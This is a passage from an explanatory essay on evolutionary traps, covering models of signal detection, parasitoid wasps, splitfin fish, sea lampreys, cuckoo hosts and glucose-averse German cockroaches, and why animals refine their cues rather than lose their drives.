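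In each period, the simulated animal either forages and gains a unit of energy, or hides and loses one. When it reaches ten units, it uses six to produce an offspring. Real predators are present in a tenth of the periods, and the cue from a predator lies two standard deviations above the cue from a safe scene. The best threshold for hiding depends on energy reserves, so a hungry animal needs stronger evidence of danger. Before the newcomers arrive, an animal lives for about 260 periods and breeds about four times.

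In a model by Trimmer and colleagues, expected reproduction fell by about 75% when newcomers that look just like predators turned up in 22.5% of situations. Reproduction was still more than 60% below its original level after the animals adopted the best thresholds and the best level of reserves for breeding under the new conditions. How closely the newcomers resembled predators mattered far more than these adjustments. Trimmer and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of learning comes only if prey can learn to tell newcomers from predators.

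This agrees with the worked case, in which changing the threshold alone recovers little. But discrimination does not evolve in the model; the researchers varied how much the newcomer looked like a predator and compared the results. The model also leaves out the time or energy an animal presumably needs to look at something for longer or grow a better sense organ. If better discrimination took enough of either, selection could favor a cruder change.

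The simulations also suggest that good discrimination in the past does not protect animals. Those that could easily tell predators from safe scenes suffered more from a newcomer that closely resembled a predator. Their cue had been so reliable that they acted on it readily, so they ran from the newcomer more often.

The simple theory has a bigger problem when the danger becomes more common. In the formula, a larger share of harmful items raises B, so the animal should become fussier. Later in 2017, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues showed in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* that the opposite can be true when an animal faces the same decision repeatedly. In their model, animals had to build up ten units of energy to breed. As predators became more common, the best strategy was to demand a stronger sign of danger before fleeing. An animal that fled from every doubtful shape would run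 down its reserves and have to forage later anyway, when the risk would be just as high.

The same reasoning may apply to toxic food. An animal can refuse anything suspicious and still eat enough when toxic items are rare, but it may have to eat items it isn't sure about when toxic ones are common. The reversal disappears if fleeing leaves reserves unchanged, and an animal should wait if the danger is likely to pass soon. If animals also face a constant risk of dying from other causes, they should become warier as predators go from rare to fairly common, then bolder again as predators become very common.

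Lynn (2005) points out that real predators attack warningly coloured prey more often when that prey is common. Models of conditioned learning had predicted that the number of attacks would stay the same or fall. Lynn proposes that signal detection theory explains the behaviour better because it includes the predator's uncertainty about what it is looking at. The pattern is weak evidence for the reversal, though, since a predator that meets more such prey could attack more of it without becoming less selective.

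All this limits when we should expect selection to weaken the drive of an animal caught in a trap. An animal can't go long without eating. If it can't tell poison from food, eating less protects it only until its reserves run low, and after that each meal is worth more to it. Selection seems more likely to weaken a drive when waiting does little harm, such as for a male that will have many more chances to mate.

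### Ignoring a lure and avoiding it

The models so far give the animal two options, but real animals often have at least three. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2022) extends signal detection theory to an animal that can approach something, avoid it or ignore it. The paper uses this to predict which animals will make mistakes in new conditions and how bad the mistakes will be, and to distinguish severe traps from moderate ones. An animal that approaches something it should flee from makes a worse mistake than one that ignores it, a difference that is lost when the model has only two options and every mistake about a lure is of the same kind.

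The third option, backing away, also helps to tell the two kinds of escape apart. An animal that has merely lost interest in food has no reason to back away from poisoned bait, so one that does must be responding to something specific to the bait. Ignoring the bait is harder to interpret, because an animal that reads the cue better but still wants food as much as before might do that too. Experiments that record only whether an animal ate the bait don't distinguish ignoring it from backing away.

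### Wasps that lay eggs in the wrong host

Parasitoids are insects that lay their eggs in or on other insects, which their young eat and eventually kill. When a foreign insect invades, native parasitoids sometimes lay eggs in it although their young can't survive there. *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance* (Kruitwagen, Beukeboom and colleagues, 2022) simulates how a population of such parasitoids might evolve. Its model is based on *Leptopilina heterotoma*, a wasp that attacks fruit fly larvae, including those of the invasive species *Drosophila suzukii*.

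Each simulated wasp inherits two traits. The first is its preference, q, which runs from −1 to +1. A wasp with a q of 0 accepts any patch of hosts it finds, one with +1 rejects every patch of the invader, and one with −1 rejects every patch of the original host. The second trait determines whether the wasp's young can survive in the original host, the invader or both. Young that can survive in both develop more slowly, so fewer of them succeed. The population starts with 500 wasps that have no preference and whose young survive only in the original host. Kruitwagen and colleagues ran each set of conditions 30 times for 1,000 generations.

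The first runs of the model held preference at 0 and assumed that the invader survived a failed attack. In these runs the wasps consistently adapted to the trap, and their young became able to live in the invader. When preference could also evolve and patches were quick to find, the population tended to split into specialists on the original host and specialists on the invader, with each group avoiding the other's host.

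When patches took longer to find, wasps in the model generally didn't evolve to avoid the wrong host completely. A wasp that rejects a patch has to search for another, and if the search takes long enough, the wasp does better to accept whatever it finds. As in the models of hungry animals, an animal loses something by refusing a lure, and the loss depends on how soon it is likely to find something better.

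The outcome also changed if a failed attack killed the invader along with the wasp's young. These attacks destroyed hosts that better-adapted wasps could have used. When preference was fixed at 0, this could prevent adaptation, and the wasps kept attacking the invader. When preference could evolve, wasps of the original type could evolve to avoid the invader, which allowed other wasps to specialize on it.

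The model supports part of the prediction about drives. A wasp still needs its drive to lay eggs because the original host is still there, and under favourable conditions selection made the wasps choosier. But the model's assumptions partly determined this result. A wasp with a q of +1 never mistakes one host for the other, and this perfect discrimination carries no fitness penalty. And since no trait in the model affects how eagerly a wasp looks for hosts, a weaker drive could not have evolved.

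Real populations may also lack the variation that the model supplies through mutation. Kruitwagen and colleagues had earlier estimated that the rate at which *L. heterotoma* attacks the invasive fly has a heritability of 0.2, meaning that genetic differences explain about a fifth of the variation in that rate. In *Limited gains in native parasitoid performance on an invasive host*, Linder, Jarrett and colleagues (2022) selected two other native parasitoids on the same fly for ten generations in the laboratory. The wasps improved little after the third generation.

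Mesterton-Gibbons, Cusumano and Hardy (2021) modelled another way a trap could end. The wasp *Trissolcus basalis* lays its eggs in those of an invasive stink bug, where most of its young die, but the choice of host also affects how large the survivors grow. Adult wasps fight over hosts, so a size advantage could make up for some of the deaths. In the model, this advantage alone was unlikely to sustain a shift towards the invader, but it could do so if wasps already in possession of a host also had an advantage in fights. The wasps would then keep the same cue and goal, but following the cue would have a different outcome.

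### Responses that selection has never tested

Two populations that behave identically can respond quite differently when conditions change. *Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) shows this with the hawk-dove game, in which animals either fight for a resource or give way. If the resource is worth 1 and the harm from a fight is 2, half of all choices should be to fight. That could happen because half the animals always fight, every animal decides at random, or every animal judges how much the resource is worth. All three give an average payoff of 0.25.

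If the resource's value then drops to 0.5, animals that always fight start to lose 0.125 per encounter, while those that always give way gain 0.125. Animals that decide at random average zero. Animals that judge the value fight less often and average 0.1875. An observer could not have predicted these differences from how often the animals fought before the drop.

The super-sweet lure in the worked case shows a similar difference. An animal that eats anything sweeter than 2.80 will also eat things far sweeter than its normal food. This readiness to respond to a stimulus it has never met is called a hidden preference, and it cannot be observed until the stimulus appears. Robertson argues in *A Cognitive Perspective on Evolutionary Traps* that hidden preferences can start evolutionary traps, because an entirely new signal can trigger a harmful response without imitating any particular older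 cue.

Biologists have mostly studied hidden preferences in connection with mating. Welsh et al. (2025) describe two hypotheses about where they come from. According to the sensory bias hypothesis, they are by-products of senses already tuned to something else, such as food or predators. According to the veiled preference hypothesis, a preference can arise without any benefit outside mating and stay hidden until a male happens to evolve the trait that triggers it. Until then it has no effect on behaviour, so selection can't act against it directly.

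In 1993 the biologists Enquist and Arak used artificial neural networks to investigate how such preferences might arise. Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a signal that depends on the total. As Kamo (2000) describes in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, the network had an artificial retina of 36 cells in a six-by-six square, connected through ten intermediate units to one output unit. The network represented a female bird, and a strong output meant that she accepted the male she was looking at. Enquist and Arak trained networks to accept a crude picture of a long-tailed bird, representing a male of the female's own species, and to reject a picture of a short-tailed bird, representing another species.

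Enquist and Arak then showed the networks new pictures. Some birds with even longer tails got a stronger response than the male used in training, though the training had included no such birds. They proposed that almost any recognition system would have biases of this kind, and that these biases could drive the evolution of extravagant ornaments.

Kamo, Kubo and Iwasa repeated the experiment in 1998 with the same pictures and the same kind of network. They changed the weights at random over many generations and kept the networks that did best. A network scored points for accepting the right male and lost points for accepting the wrong male or a random pattern. By the end of training, the networks did not prefer exaggerated tails and were most likely to accept the male used in training. Kamo concluded that the earlier result was "completely wrong" and attributed it to a poor choice of training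 procedure.

Even after longer and more careful selection, the networks still accepted unfamiliar patterns that looked enough like the right male. They also learned much better when they had to reject the same 20 random patterns throughout than when new ones appeared in every generation. Selecting against a fixed set of wrong answers is evidently easier than selecting against wrong answers in general. By analogy, it should be easier for a population to evolve to reject one lure than to reject lures in general.

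Other critics questioned whether the networks could show anything about animals. In 1994 Enquist and Arak had published a second simulation, in which networks and patterns evolved together and the patterns became symmetrical. Bullock and Cliff (1996), in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, traced this apparent preference for complex symmetry to the way the researchers had presented the patterns. They got the same result when they copied the procedure, which showed each pattern in nine positions and rotated it in steps of 90 degrees. When they used steps of 22.5 degrees instead, the patterns became more uniform, tending towards blocks of a single bold colour. Even patterns that started out symmetrical lost their structure.

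*An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* objects more broadly that such simple networks may differ in important ways from the recognition systems of real animals. For example, their responses to exaggerated signals may not closely match those of animals. Defenders replied that the models were never meant to copy a particular animal. They argued that if even the simplest network responds to things it has never encountered, a brain with many more connections should be more likely to do so.

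The reply holds for the general claim that hidden preferences exist. Kamo's results support that claim, since the networks still accepted unfamiliar patterns after the bias towards long tails had gone. The reply doesn't hold for predictions about which new stimuli will attract a given animal, because those depend on the details of training, and networks trained on the same target can end up with different hidden preferences. Two populations that had evolved to refuse the same lure might therefore be vulnerable to different new lures.

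The two sides later worked together. Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) simulated signals and recognition evolving in response to each other, and argue that biases in recognition can promote exaggerated signals even when these are costly. They also compared networks that inherit recognition with networks that have to learn it. In the version in Kamo's thesis, each generation of learners started with fresh weights, and signals became more exaggerated than when networks inherited their recognition. This is likely because selection can reduce an inherited system's excess responses over many generations, while a learner has only its own lifetime to do so. If real animals are similar, those that learn to avoid a lure may be easier to catch with an exaggerated signal than those that evolved to avoid it.

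## Comparisons between species whose ancestors were deceived

In mathematical models, when a drive has other uses, selection improves how an animal reads a cue and leaves the drive unchanged. Most traps made by people are only decades old, so they are a poor test of this prediction. Natural deceptions have had far longer to shape the animals they deceive. Males of some fish species, for example, court with a body part that looks like food, and females have faced this sensory trap for a great many generations. A deceived species often has living relatives whose males don't use the trick, so biologists can compare the deceived species with its relatives.

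A male fish, unlike a beer bottle, can evolve. In 1998 the biologists Brett Holland and William Rice proposed the chase-away model of how such a contest might go. It starts when some males have a new trait that happens to trigger an existing response in females. Females that respond strongly leave fewer descendants, perhaps because they mate too often or with poor partners, so resistance spreads. An ordinary version of the trait then stops attracting females, and selection favours males with an exaggerated one. Females evolve more resistance, and the cycle repeats. Saldívar Lemus explains in *Coevolución antagonista* (2010) that females in this model can resist by requiring a stronger signal or by losing their preference for the trait altogether.

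### The false worm on a splitfin's tail

Splitfins are small freshwater fish from central Mexico. Males of several species have a yellow band at the end of the tail, sometimes set off by a black one. When the tail moves, the band looks like a quivering yellow worm, about as long as the damselfly larvae that splitfins eat. In 2005 Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramírez published tests of six species whose males range from having no band to a very bright one. They scored how strongly the yellow stood out on the males' tails in each species and recorded whether hungry fish bit a banded tail.

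| Species | Male's tail | Band score | Bit the banded tail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Xenotoca eiseni* | No band, orange fins | 0.39 | Yes |
| *Characodon audax* | No band, black fins | 0.55 | Yes |
| *Xenoophorus captivus* | Faint band | 1.84 | Yes |
| *Xenotoca variata* | Clear band | 3.57 | No |
| *Chapalichthys pardalis* | Bright band | 5.68 | No |
| *Ameca splendens* | Brightest band | 7.96 | A little |

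Before the feeding test, the fish went without food for a day. They then saw two tails, one with a band and one without, sticking out of small boxes that a motor rocked gently. Most species saw the tails of *X. variata*, but the two species with the brightest bands saw those of *A. splendens*. In species whose males had more elaborate bands, both sexes responded less to the band.

In the courtship test, each female could spend five minutes near either of two males, one of which had a more conspicuous band. Where males had no band or only a faint one, the researchers painted one on with nail varnish. Females of all six species spent more time near the male with the more conspicuous band. So the attraction exists even in species whose males have no band, and persists in species that have largely stopped treating the band as food.

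The most useful result comes from *X. variata*, which never bit the bands of its own species. When Macías Garcia and Ramírez showed these fish the more conspicuous bands of *C. pardalis* and *A. splendens*, they visited more often, stayed longer and directed more bites at the banded tails. This novel-stimulus test shows that the fish were still ready to snap at something yellow and quivering, although they had stopped snapping at their own species' bands.

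The bites don't show how the fish had managed this. They may have a higher threshold, which their own males' bands no longer reach but brighter ones do. Or they may discriminate better, by recognising some feature of their own males' tails. They would then still be fooled by another species' tail because it lacks that feature. Macías Garcia and Ramírez had no evidence about the mechanism and left both possibilities open. Later accounts are firmer but disagree. Saldívar Lemus credits the females with better discrimination, while Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*, write that the females evolved a higher threshold.

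A higher threshold is probably not the whole explanation. When *C. audax* could choose between a banded tail and a real damselfly larva as long as the band, it attacked the tail first and turned to the larva afterwards. If a band is a stronger stimulus than a larva, a fish that merely raised its threshold enough to ignore bands would ignore larvae too. Macías Garcia and Ramírez therefore suggested that females had separated their feeding response from their sexual one, which would let them keep catching prey.

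The experiments in Saldívar Lemus's undergraduate thesis, which Macías Garcia supervised, give some support to this. Each pregnant female spent a week in a tank with five damselfly larvae, and Saldívar Lemus replaced the larvae as the fish ate them. Two males with bright bands swam in the tank next door. Females of *C. pardalis*, which hadn't bitten the bands in 2005, ate about two larvae a day, so they could evidently ignore the bands and still recognise food.

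The same experiments show how failing to make the distinction can harm females. Females of *X. eiseni*, whose own males have no band, spent about a fifth of the observed time watching or chasing the males next door and less than 1% of it looking for food. They lost nearly 10% of their weight in the week. When Saldívar Lemus instead put *X. captivus* males, whose bands are barely visible, next door, the females spent about 2% of their time on the males and 11% looking for food, and they lost only about half as much weight. They didn't eat significantly more larvae, so Saldívar Lemus attributes much of the difference in weight loss to less swimming. The two sets of males belonged to different species, however, so something other than the band may have made the *X. captivus* males less distracting.

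Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus (2012), in *Foraging costs drive female resistance to a sensory trap*, also found that females foraged less efficiently when they could see an ornament that resembled food. This happened when the food they were looking for shared visual features with the ornament, and the effect was larger in some species than in others. Under the chase-away model, resistance spreads only if females suffer this kind of harm.

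Not all the species fared as the model predicts. In the thesis, *C. audax* should have suffered badly, because its males have no band and it readily bites the bands of others. Instead it ate the most larvae, nearly 16 in the week, and lost almost no weight. Saldívar Lemus suggests that it hunts more by movement than by colour. *A. splendens* should have done well but ate few larvae and lost about 9% of its weight, probably because it eats mostly plants. Among the other four species, females did better the more elaborate their own males' bands were, without exception. But four species would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24, and the reasons for excluding the other two came only after their results had contradicted the prediction.

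The diet of *A. splendens* also complicates the 2005 result. A fish that mostly eats plants might bite a false worm less often because it is less interested in worms. Saldívar Lemus proposes that the species escaped the trap by turning to food that looks nothing like a band. That would be a change of goal, at least for prey, and it is the only candidate for one among the six species.

The evidence for this is weak. *A. splendens* lost about 6% of its weight in a week with pondweed in the tank and 9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if eating plants does protect the species from the harm the trap causes, it may have started eating them for an unrelated reason. It also hasn't completely lost interest in prey. In pilot trials for the 2005 study, *A. splendens* often bit the band when a damselfly larva was also present, which suggests that the sight of real prey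 can bring back the old response.

If females no longer take the band for food, their continued attraction to it needs another explanation. Macías Garcia and Ramírez think the band has become an honest signal, meaning one that only males in good condition can maintain. Males of *A. splendens* kept in outdoor ponds had lost about three times as much tissue from the edge of the tail as females had, mostly from the band. When the researchers clipped males' fins, the males that regrew more tissue lost more weight. A male with an intact bright band has therefore either avoided much of the biting or lost weight regrowing the tissue. The study didn't measure whether females that choose such males have better offspring.

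In another fish, the swordtail characin, females' responses to food and to courtship still seem to be connected. Males have a flag-like growth on the gill cover that imitates food. According to *Does female feeding motivation affect the response to a food-mimicking male ornament* (2013), unfed females responded more strongly to the ornament than fed females did, and had a stronger preference for large ones. Varying hunger would also be a good test for splitfins. If the two responses have separated in female *C. pardalis*, hunger shouldn't make a male's band more attractive to them.

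### Lampreys that follow one smell for two reasons

Sea lampreys are jawless fish that feed on the blood of other fish. They spend their first years as larvae buried in the beds of streams, then move to a lake or the sea, and finally swim up a stream to spawn and die. They choose that stream by the smell of larvae, which is a good sign that young lampreys can survive there, rather than returning to the one where they hatched. One attractive ingredient of the smell is a bile compound called 3kPZS. Mature males release large amounts of the same compound from their gills, and it draws females to their nests.

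Evidence from other lampreys suggests that females were attracted to 3kPZS before males used it as a signal. Buchinger, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for a receiver bias underlying female preference*, found that migrating female silver lampreys swim upstream in response to 3kPZS, although males of that species don't release enough of it for females to detect in a natural stream. Male sea lampreys therefore seem to have taken over a cue that once led females only to nursery streams.

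Larvae and males both release 3kPZS, so a female that is ready to spawn could waste time following larvae. She has at most about a week to find a mate, and larvae live just downstream of the nests and sometimes among them. Buchinger, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *A pheromone antagonist liberates female sea lamprey from a sensory trap*, discovered how she avoids this mistake. Both larvae and males also release PZS, but larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, while males release less. In spawning females, PZS reduces the electrical response to 3kPZS, and it removes the preference for 3kPZS when the mixture contains at least as much PZS as 3kPZS. Synthetic mixtures of the two compounds, in the proportions typical of larvae and males, were enough to reproduce the choice that females make between the natural odours.

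This is cue refinement with a known mechanism. A spawning female still pursues 3kPZS, but only when it isn't accompanied by too much PZS. The change also happens within each female's life. In *Female sea lamprey shift orientation toward a conspecific chemical cue*, Brant, Johnson and colleagues (2016) found that maturing females became increasingly drawn to the exact source of 3kPZS and lost their preference for larval odour. PZS is weakly attractive to migrating adults, according to Beauséjour, Zielinski and Dubuc (2025) in *Behavioral, Endocrine, and Neuronal Responses to Odors in Lampreys*, so it doesn't repel lampreys at every age.

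Fissette and colleagues then asked whether the deception had also altered the original response. If confusing the two smells harmed migrating females, they should have evolved to do the opposite of spawning females, following the smell of larvae and ignoring that of males. The researchers tested this in a 250-metre stretch of the Ocqueoc River in Michigan, where an island divides the water into two channels. A barrier downstream keeps wild sea lampreys out, so there was no odour from other spawning fish. At night, the team pumped odours into the channels, released females carrying electronic tags, and recorded which channel each one entered.

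Migrating females were drawn to synthetic mixtures in the ratios typical of larvae (ten parts PZS to one part 3kPZS) and of males (a hundred parts 3kPZS to one part PZS). When the two mixtures were in separate channels, the females showed no significant preference. But only 31 of the 140 females in that comparison swam up and entered a channel, so it could have missed a modest preference.

Natural odours gave a different result. Females were drawn to water from larvae and to water from males when either was offered alone, but they preferred the larval water when offered both, so they can tell the two apart in some way. Fissette and colleagues suspect that larval odour contains other attractants that males don't release. They couldn't rule out that migrating females have evolved to use some molecule other than PZS to distinguish the 3kPZS of larvae from that of males.

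Even so, migrating females clearly still respond to 3kPZS, with or without much PZS. The old response survives during migration, while spawning females have added a restriction to it. This doesn't show that the response would survive a harmful deception, because a migrating female probably loses little by following a male's smell. She can't spawn yet, and a stream with males in it is likely to be a suitable place to breed.

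A restriction that works against one source of confusion may not work against another. Sea lampreys have invaded the Great Lakes, where the native chestnut lamprey also lives. In a field test reported in *Pheromone pollution from invasive sea lamprey misguides a native confamilial* (2020), every female chestnut lamprey chose the odour of male sea lampreys over that of males of her own species.

### Birds that reject the egg but feed the chick

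A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs and chicks out of the nest, and the hosts feed it until it is several times their size. The cuckoo exploits the hosts' drive to feed whatever begs in their nest.

Many cuckoo hosts have evolved a defence against foreign eggs. In the 1980s the zoologists Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke put model eggs in the nests of various British birds. Species that cuckoos could use as hosts often rejected eggs that looked unlike their own, while species unsuitable as hosts, because they feed their young on seeds or nest in small holes, mostly accepted them. This pattern suggests that the ancestors of today's hosts also accepted odd eggs, and that their descendants evolved to reject them because of cuckoos.

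Hosts that reject an egg for having the wrong spots will usually still feed a chick that looks nothing like their own, even one from a species that never parasitizes them. When Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble placed single blackbird chicks in reed warbler nests in the 1990s, the warblers fed them, and brought more food if a loudspeaker by the nest played a cuckoo chick's begging calls. Egg rejection has therefore left the drive to feed intact, and a parasite that gets past the egg stage can still exploit it.

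In 1993 Arnon Lotem explained why hosts might be better off without a defence against cuckoo chicks. Some hosts learn what their eggs look like from the first clutch they lay. If a cuckoo has added an egg to that clutch, the bird learns to accept its own eggs and one wrong kind, which is a small mistake. But a cuckoo chick is alone in the nest by the time the bird could learn from it. A bird that learned what its chicks look like from that brood would accept only cuckoos and reject its own young for the rest of its life.

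A simplified calculation shows how large this cost is. Suppose a bird has n broods in its life, a cuckoo takes over a share p of them, and deserting a cuckoo chick saves a fraction s of the value of a brood, because the bird may have time to nest again. The expected number of successful broods is then:

accept every chick: n(1 − p)

learn from the first brood: (1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)(1 − p + ps)]

The 1 − p at the front of the second line is the chance that the first brood is the bird's own. If it isn't, the bird raises none of its own young, then or later. Comparing the two lines shows that learning does better only if s is greater than 1, meaning that deserting is worth more than a whole brood. This holds however common cuckoos are and however long the bird lives.

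If a bird has four broods, a cuckoo is in one nest out of five, and rejecting a cuckoo chick saves an average of 0.3 of a brood (s = 0.3), a bird that accepts every chick raises 3.2 broods on average. One that learns to recognize its chicks raises 2.9. Learning to recognize eggs works better, because throwing out a cuckoo's egg can save nearly the whole brood and a bird that learns wrongly still accepts its own eggs. If s is 0.9 for eggs, a bird that learns them raises 3.6 broods.

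Hosts thus appear to keep feeding cuckoos because they have no safe way to learn which chicks are theirs. They can't solve the problem by feeding all chicks less, since their own young depend on the same drive to feed. But Lotem's argument applies only when a bird learns to recognize its chicks from its first brood and the parasite's chick removes the host's eggs or young from the nest. A host with an unlearned rule could avoid the risk of learning to recognize the wrong chick.

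The superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird, may have found such a rule. Naomi Langmore, Sarah Hunt and Kilner reported in 2003 that these wrens deserted 40% of nests containing a lone chick of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, which specialises in fairy-wrens. They deserted every nest with a chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which only occasionally lays in their nests, and never deserted their own broods. A chick's being alone in the nest seems to be part of the cue, and a bird could respond to that without first learning what its own chicks look like.

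If the wrens had evolved a weaker drive to feed, they should have neglected some of their own broods too and treated the two cuckoos alike. The difference in how they treated the cuckoos suggests that the wrens are reading features of the chick. Langmore and colleagues think that this has favoured bronze-cuckoo chicks that resemble the hosts' young.

### What living species can't reveal

All these comparisons use one living species as a stand-in for another's ancestor, which can be misleading. In the simplest reconstructions of the splitfin family tree, the yellow band either arose seven times, or arose six times and disappeared once. *X. eiseni*, used as an example of a fish that has never had to resist the band, may have had banded ancestors. The line leading to *C. audax* split from the others about 14.9 million years ago, according to a date Saldívar Lemus quotes, so its hunting habits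 have had plenty of time to change for reasons unrelated to bands.

Lampreys raise the same difficulty. Male chestnut lampreys also signal with 3kPZS, and *Phylogenetic distribution of a male pheromone that may exploit a nonsexual preference* favours the view that the signal evolved separately in chestnut and sea lampreys. But it can't rule out that an older ancestor had the signal and other species lost it. If so, the silver lamprey's response to 3kPZS might not show how lampreys responded before any male used the compound.

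A drive that is intact today may also have weakened in the past. When yellow bands first appeared, the female splitfins that did best may have been those with less appetite for anything wormlike. Once their descendants could tell a tail from a larva, a full appetite would have been an advantage again, and selection could have restored it. A living fish would look the same whether or not this had happened. A small permanent loss of appetite would be almost as hard to detect, because the species also differ in diet and hunting style.

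Extinction may hide other cases. If a population responded to a deception by feeding so much less that it died out, it left no living fish to compare.

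## Cockroaches that evolved to refuse poisoned bait

Researchers at North Carolina State University can directly observe what German cockroaches were like before they evolved to refuse sugary baits, because they keep a strain that came from Florida in 1947, long before those baits went on the market. They also keep a strain that came from Florida in 1989 and refuses the baits. They can record from the same nerve cells in both strains and crossbreed the two.

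People have mixed poison into jelly and peanut butter since the 18th century, but commercial baits transformed cockroach control only in the mid-1980s, according to *Glucose aversion* (Wada-Katsumata and Schal, 2024). These baits combined an insecticide with sugar, typically corn syrup, which contains glucose and fructose. They worked very well at first because sweetness had been a dependable sign of food, and cockroaches must eat to grow and breed.

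Within a few years the baits began to fail. Cockroaches from an apartment in Gainesville, Florida, had no resistance to the insecticide, but they wouldn't eat the bait. In 1993 the entomologists Jules Silverman and D. N. Bieman traced the refusal to one ingredient, glucose, and showed that the aversion was inherited rather than learned.

One major gene controls glucose aversion. When researchers crossed purebred glucose-averse cockroaches with ordinary ones, all the offspring refused glucose. When they crossed those offspring with each other, three-quarters of the next generation refused it and a quarter ate it, as expected if the averse version of the gene is dominant. The dominance is incomplete, since cockroaches with two copies are about ten times as sensitive to glucose as those with one. But a single copy is enough to make a cockroach refuse strong glucose, so selection could favour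 the averse version while it was still rare.

Seven of 19 field populations (37%) in a later survey contained glucose-averse cockroaches. Ten of the 19 came from a single city, Raleigh in North Carolina, so this isn't a worldwide estimate. A population counted if it held any averse insects, and their share ranged from 0.5% in one from Moscow to 30% in one from Puerto Rico. Nobody knows where the gene came from. Silverman and the geneticist Mary Ross suggested in 1994 that it might be much older than baits, and might once have protected cockroaches from plant poisons that contain glucose. They also found that field populations avoided bait if people had used bait against them before, which suggests that baits made the trait common, whatever its origin.

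### What glucose does to the taste neurons

An insect tastes with tiny hairs, each with a pore at the tip and several nerve cells inside. In *Changes in Taste Neurons Support the Emergence of an Adaptive Behavior*, Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Schal (2013) studied hairs on the paraglossae, small mouthparts that taste food just before the insect swallows it. They applied a solution to a hair and measured the electrical impulses that followed. Different nerve cells produce impulses of different shapes, so the researchers could tell which ones had fired.

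Each hair contained four neurons. Two of them responded to sugars and caffeine alike, so they couldn't explain why a cockroach eats one and rejects the other. The other two were selective:

| Substance | Sweet neuron, ordinary insect | Bitter neuron, ordinary insect | Sweet neuron, averse insect | Bitter neuron, averse insect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fructose | Fires | No response | Fires | No response |
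| Caffeine | No response | Fires | No response | Fires |
| Glucose | Fires | No response | Fires weakly | Fires |

In averse insects, glucose excites the bitter neuron, as caffeine does. It also excites the sweet neuron, but less than in ordinary insects. Either the sweet neuron had become less sensitive to glucose or something was suppressing it. To test this, the researchers added glucose to fructose. In ordinary insects, the sweet neuron responded more strongly to the mixture than to fructose alone, but in averse insects it responded less strongly, as it did when they added caffeine to fructose. Bitter substances suppress sweet neurons in other insects too, so the weaker sweet response is probably a side effect of the change in the bitter neuron.

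The rest of the taste system seems unchanged. Averse and ordinary cockroaches responded alike to fructose and caffeine, both in their neurons and in what they would drink. Most recordings from averse insects came from a line that the researchers had bred back to ordinary cockroaches for eight generations, so an unrelated difference between the strains is less likely to have produced the result. Two field populations showed the same pattern.

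Wada-Katsumata, Robertson and colleagues (2018) report in *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in Food Preferences* that injecting glucose into the body cavity did not harm glucose-averse cockroaches. After the injection, they still refused to eat glucose, and ordinary cockroaches still ate it. The aversion is therefore a response to the taste of glucose, not to its effects inside the body.

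It is less clear exactly what changed in the bitter neuron. Neurons detect substances with receptors, proteins that particular molecules fit into. A mutation may have reshaped one of the bitter neuron's receptors so that glucose fits it, or the bitter neuron may have begun to make a receptor that normally belongs to the sweet one. Methyl β-D-glucose, a close chemical relative of glucose, gives some support to the first explanation. It excites neither neuron in ordinary cockroaches, but it excites the bitter neuron in averse ones. A sweet receptor made by the bitter neuron shouldn't detect it unless the receptor had also changed shape. As of 2024, researchers had not found which of the cockroach's about 545 taste receptors is responsible. The general account has held up, though, and *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests* (Ahmad, Panhalkar and colleagues, 2026) repeats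 it.

### Changing the sugar

Bait makers changed their recipes, at considerable cost. In effect, each new sugar was a novel-stimulus test.

Glucose-averse cockroaches still accept fructose, and poisoned fructose bait can still kill them. Wada-Katsumata and Schal (2021), in *Salivary Digestion Extends the Range of Sugar-Aversions in the German Cockroach*, found that averse females drank as much fructose solution as ordinary females. McPherson, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2023), in *Glucose- and disaccharide-containing baits impede secondary mortality in glucose-averse German cockroaches*, fed ordinary females four baits that differed only in their sugar. They then gave the females' droppings, which newly hatched cockroaches normally eat, to young of both types. Droppings from the fructose bait killed averse and ordinary young at similar rates, but droppings from the glucose, sucrose and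 maltose baits killed fewer of the averse young.

Sucrose and maltose fail because the cockroach's saliva releases glucose from them. Sucrose is glucose joined to fructose, and maltose is two joined glucose units. In the 2021 experiments, glucose-averse females began to drink both sugars but stopped within seconds. When Wada-Katsumata and Schal mixed the sugars with cockroach saliva and waited five minutes, averse females often refused them from the start. The females accepted the mixture again if it also contained acarbose, a drug that blocks some of the enzymes that split sugars. An averse cockroach evidently likes these sugars until its saliva has released enough glucose to taste. By then it has swallowed a little of the bait, and the researchers worry that such small doses will favour insects that can tolerate the poison.

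A glucose-averse cockroach may even refuse a fructose bait if it carries a scent the insect has learned to avoid. In *Olfactory Learning Supports an Adaptive Sugar-Aversion Gustatory Phenotype in the German Cockroach*, Wada-Katsumata and Schal (2021) gave groups of males access to solutions of sugar or caffeine placed next to a vanilla or chocolate scent. Ordinary males learned to prefer a scent that accompanied glucose, while averse males learned to avoid it after three one-hour sessions and remembered for about three days. When one scent accompanied glucose and the other caffeine, only about 40% of averse males later approached either scent, compared with 90% of untrained ones.

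The novel-stimulus test therefore needs a bait with a new smell as well as a new sugar. If averse cockroaches ignored a new bait that smelled like the old one, a researcher might conclude that they had lost their appetite when they had only learned to avoid the smell.

### Cockroaches that refuse four sugars

A strain from Cincinnati, Ohio, was harder to explain. In 2004 the entomologists Wang, Scharf and Bennett reported that these cockroaches avoided various commercial baits and plain agar jelly containing glucose, fructose, sucrose or maltose. Because they avoided so many sugars, they might have lost their appetite for sugar altogether.

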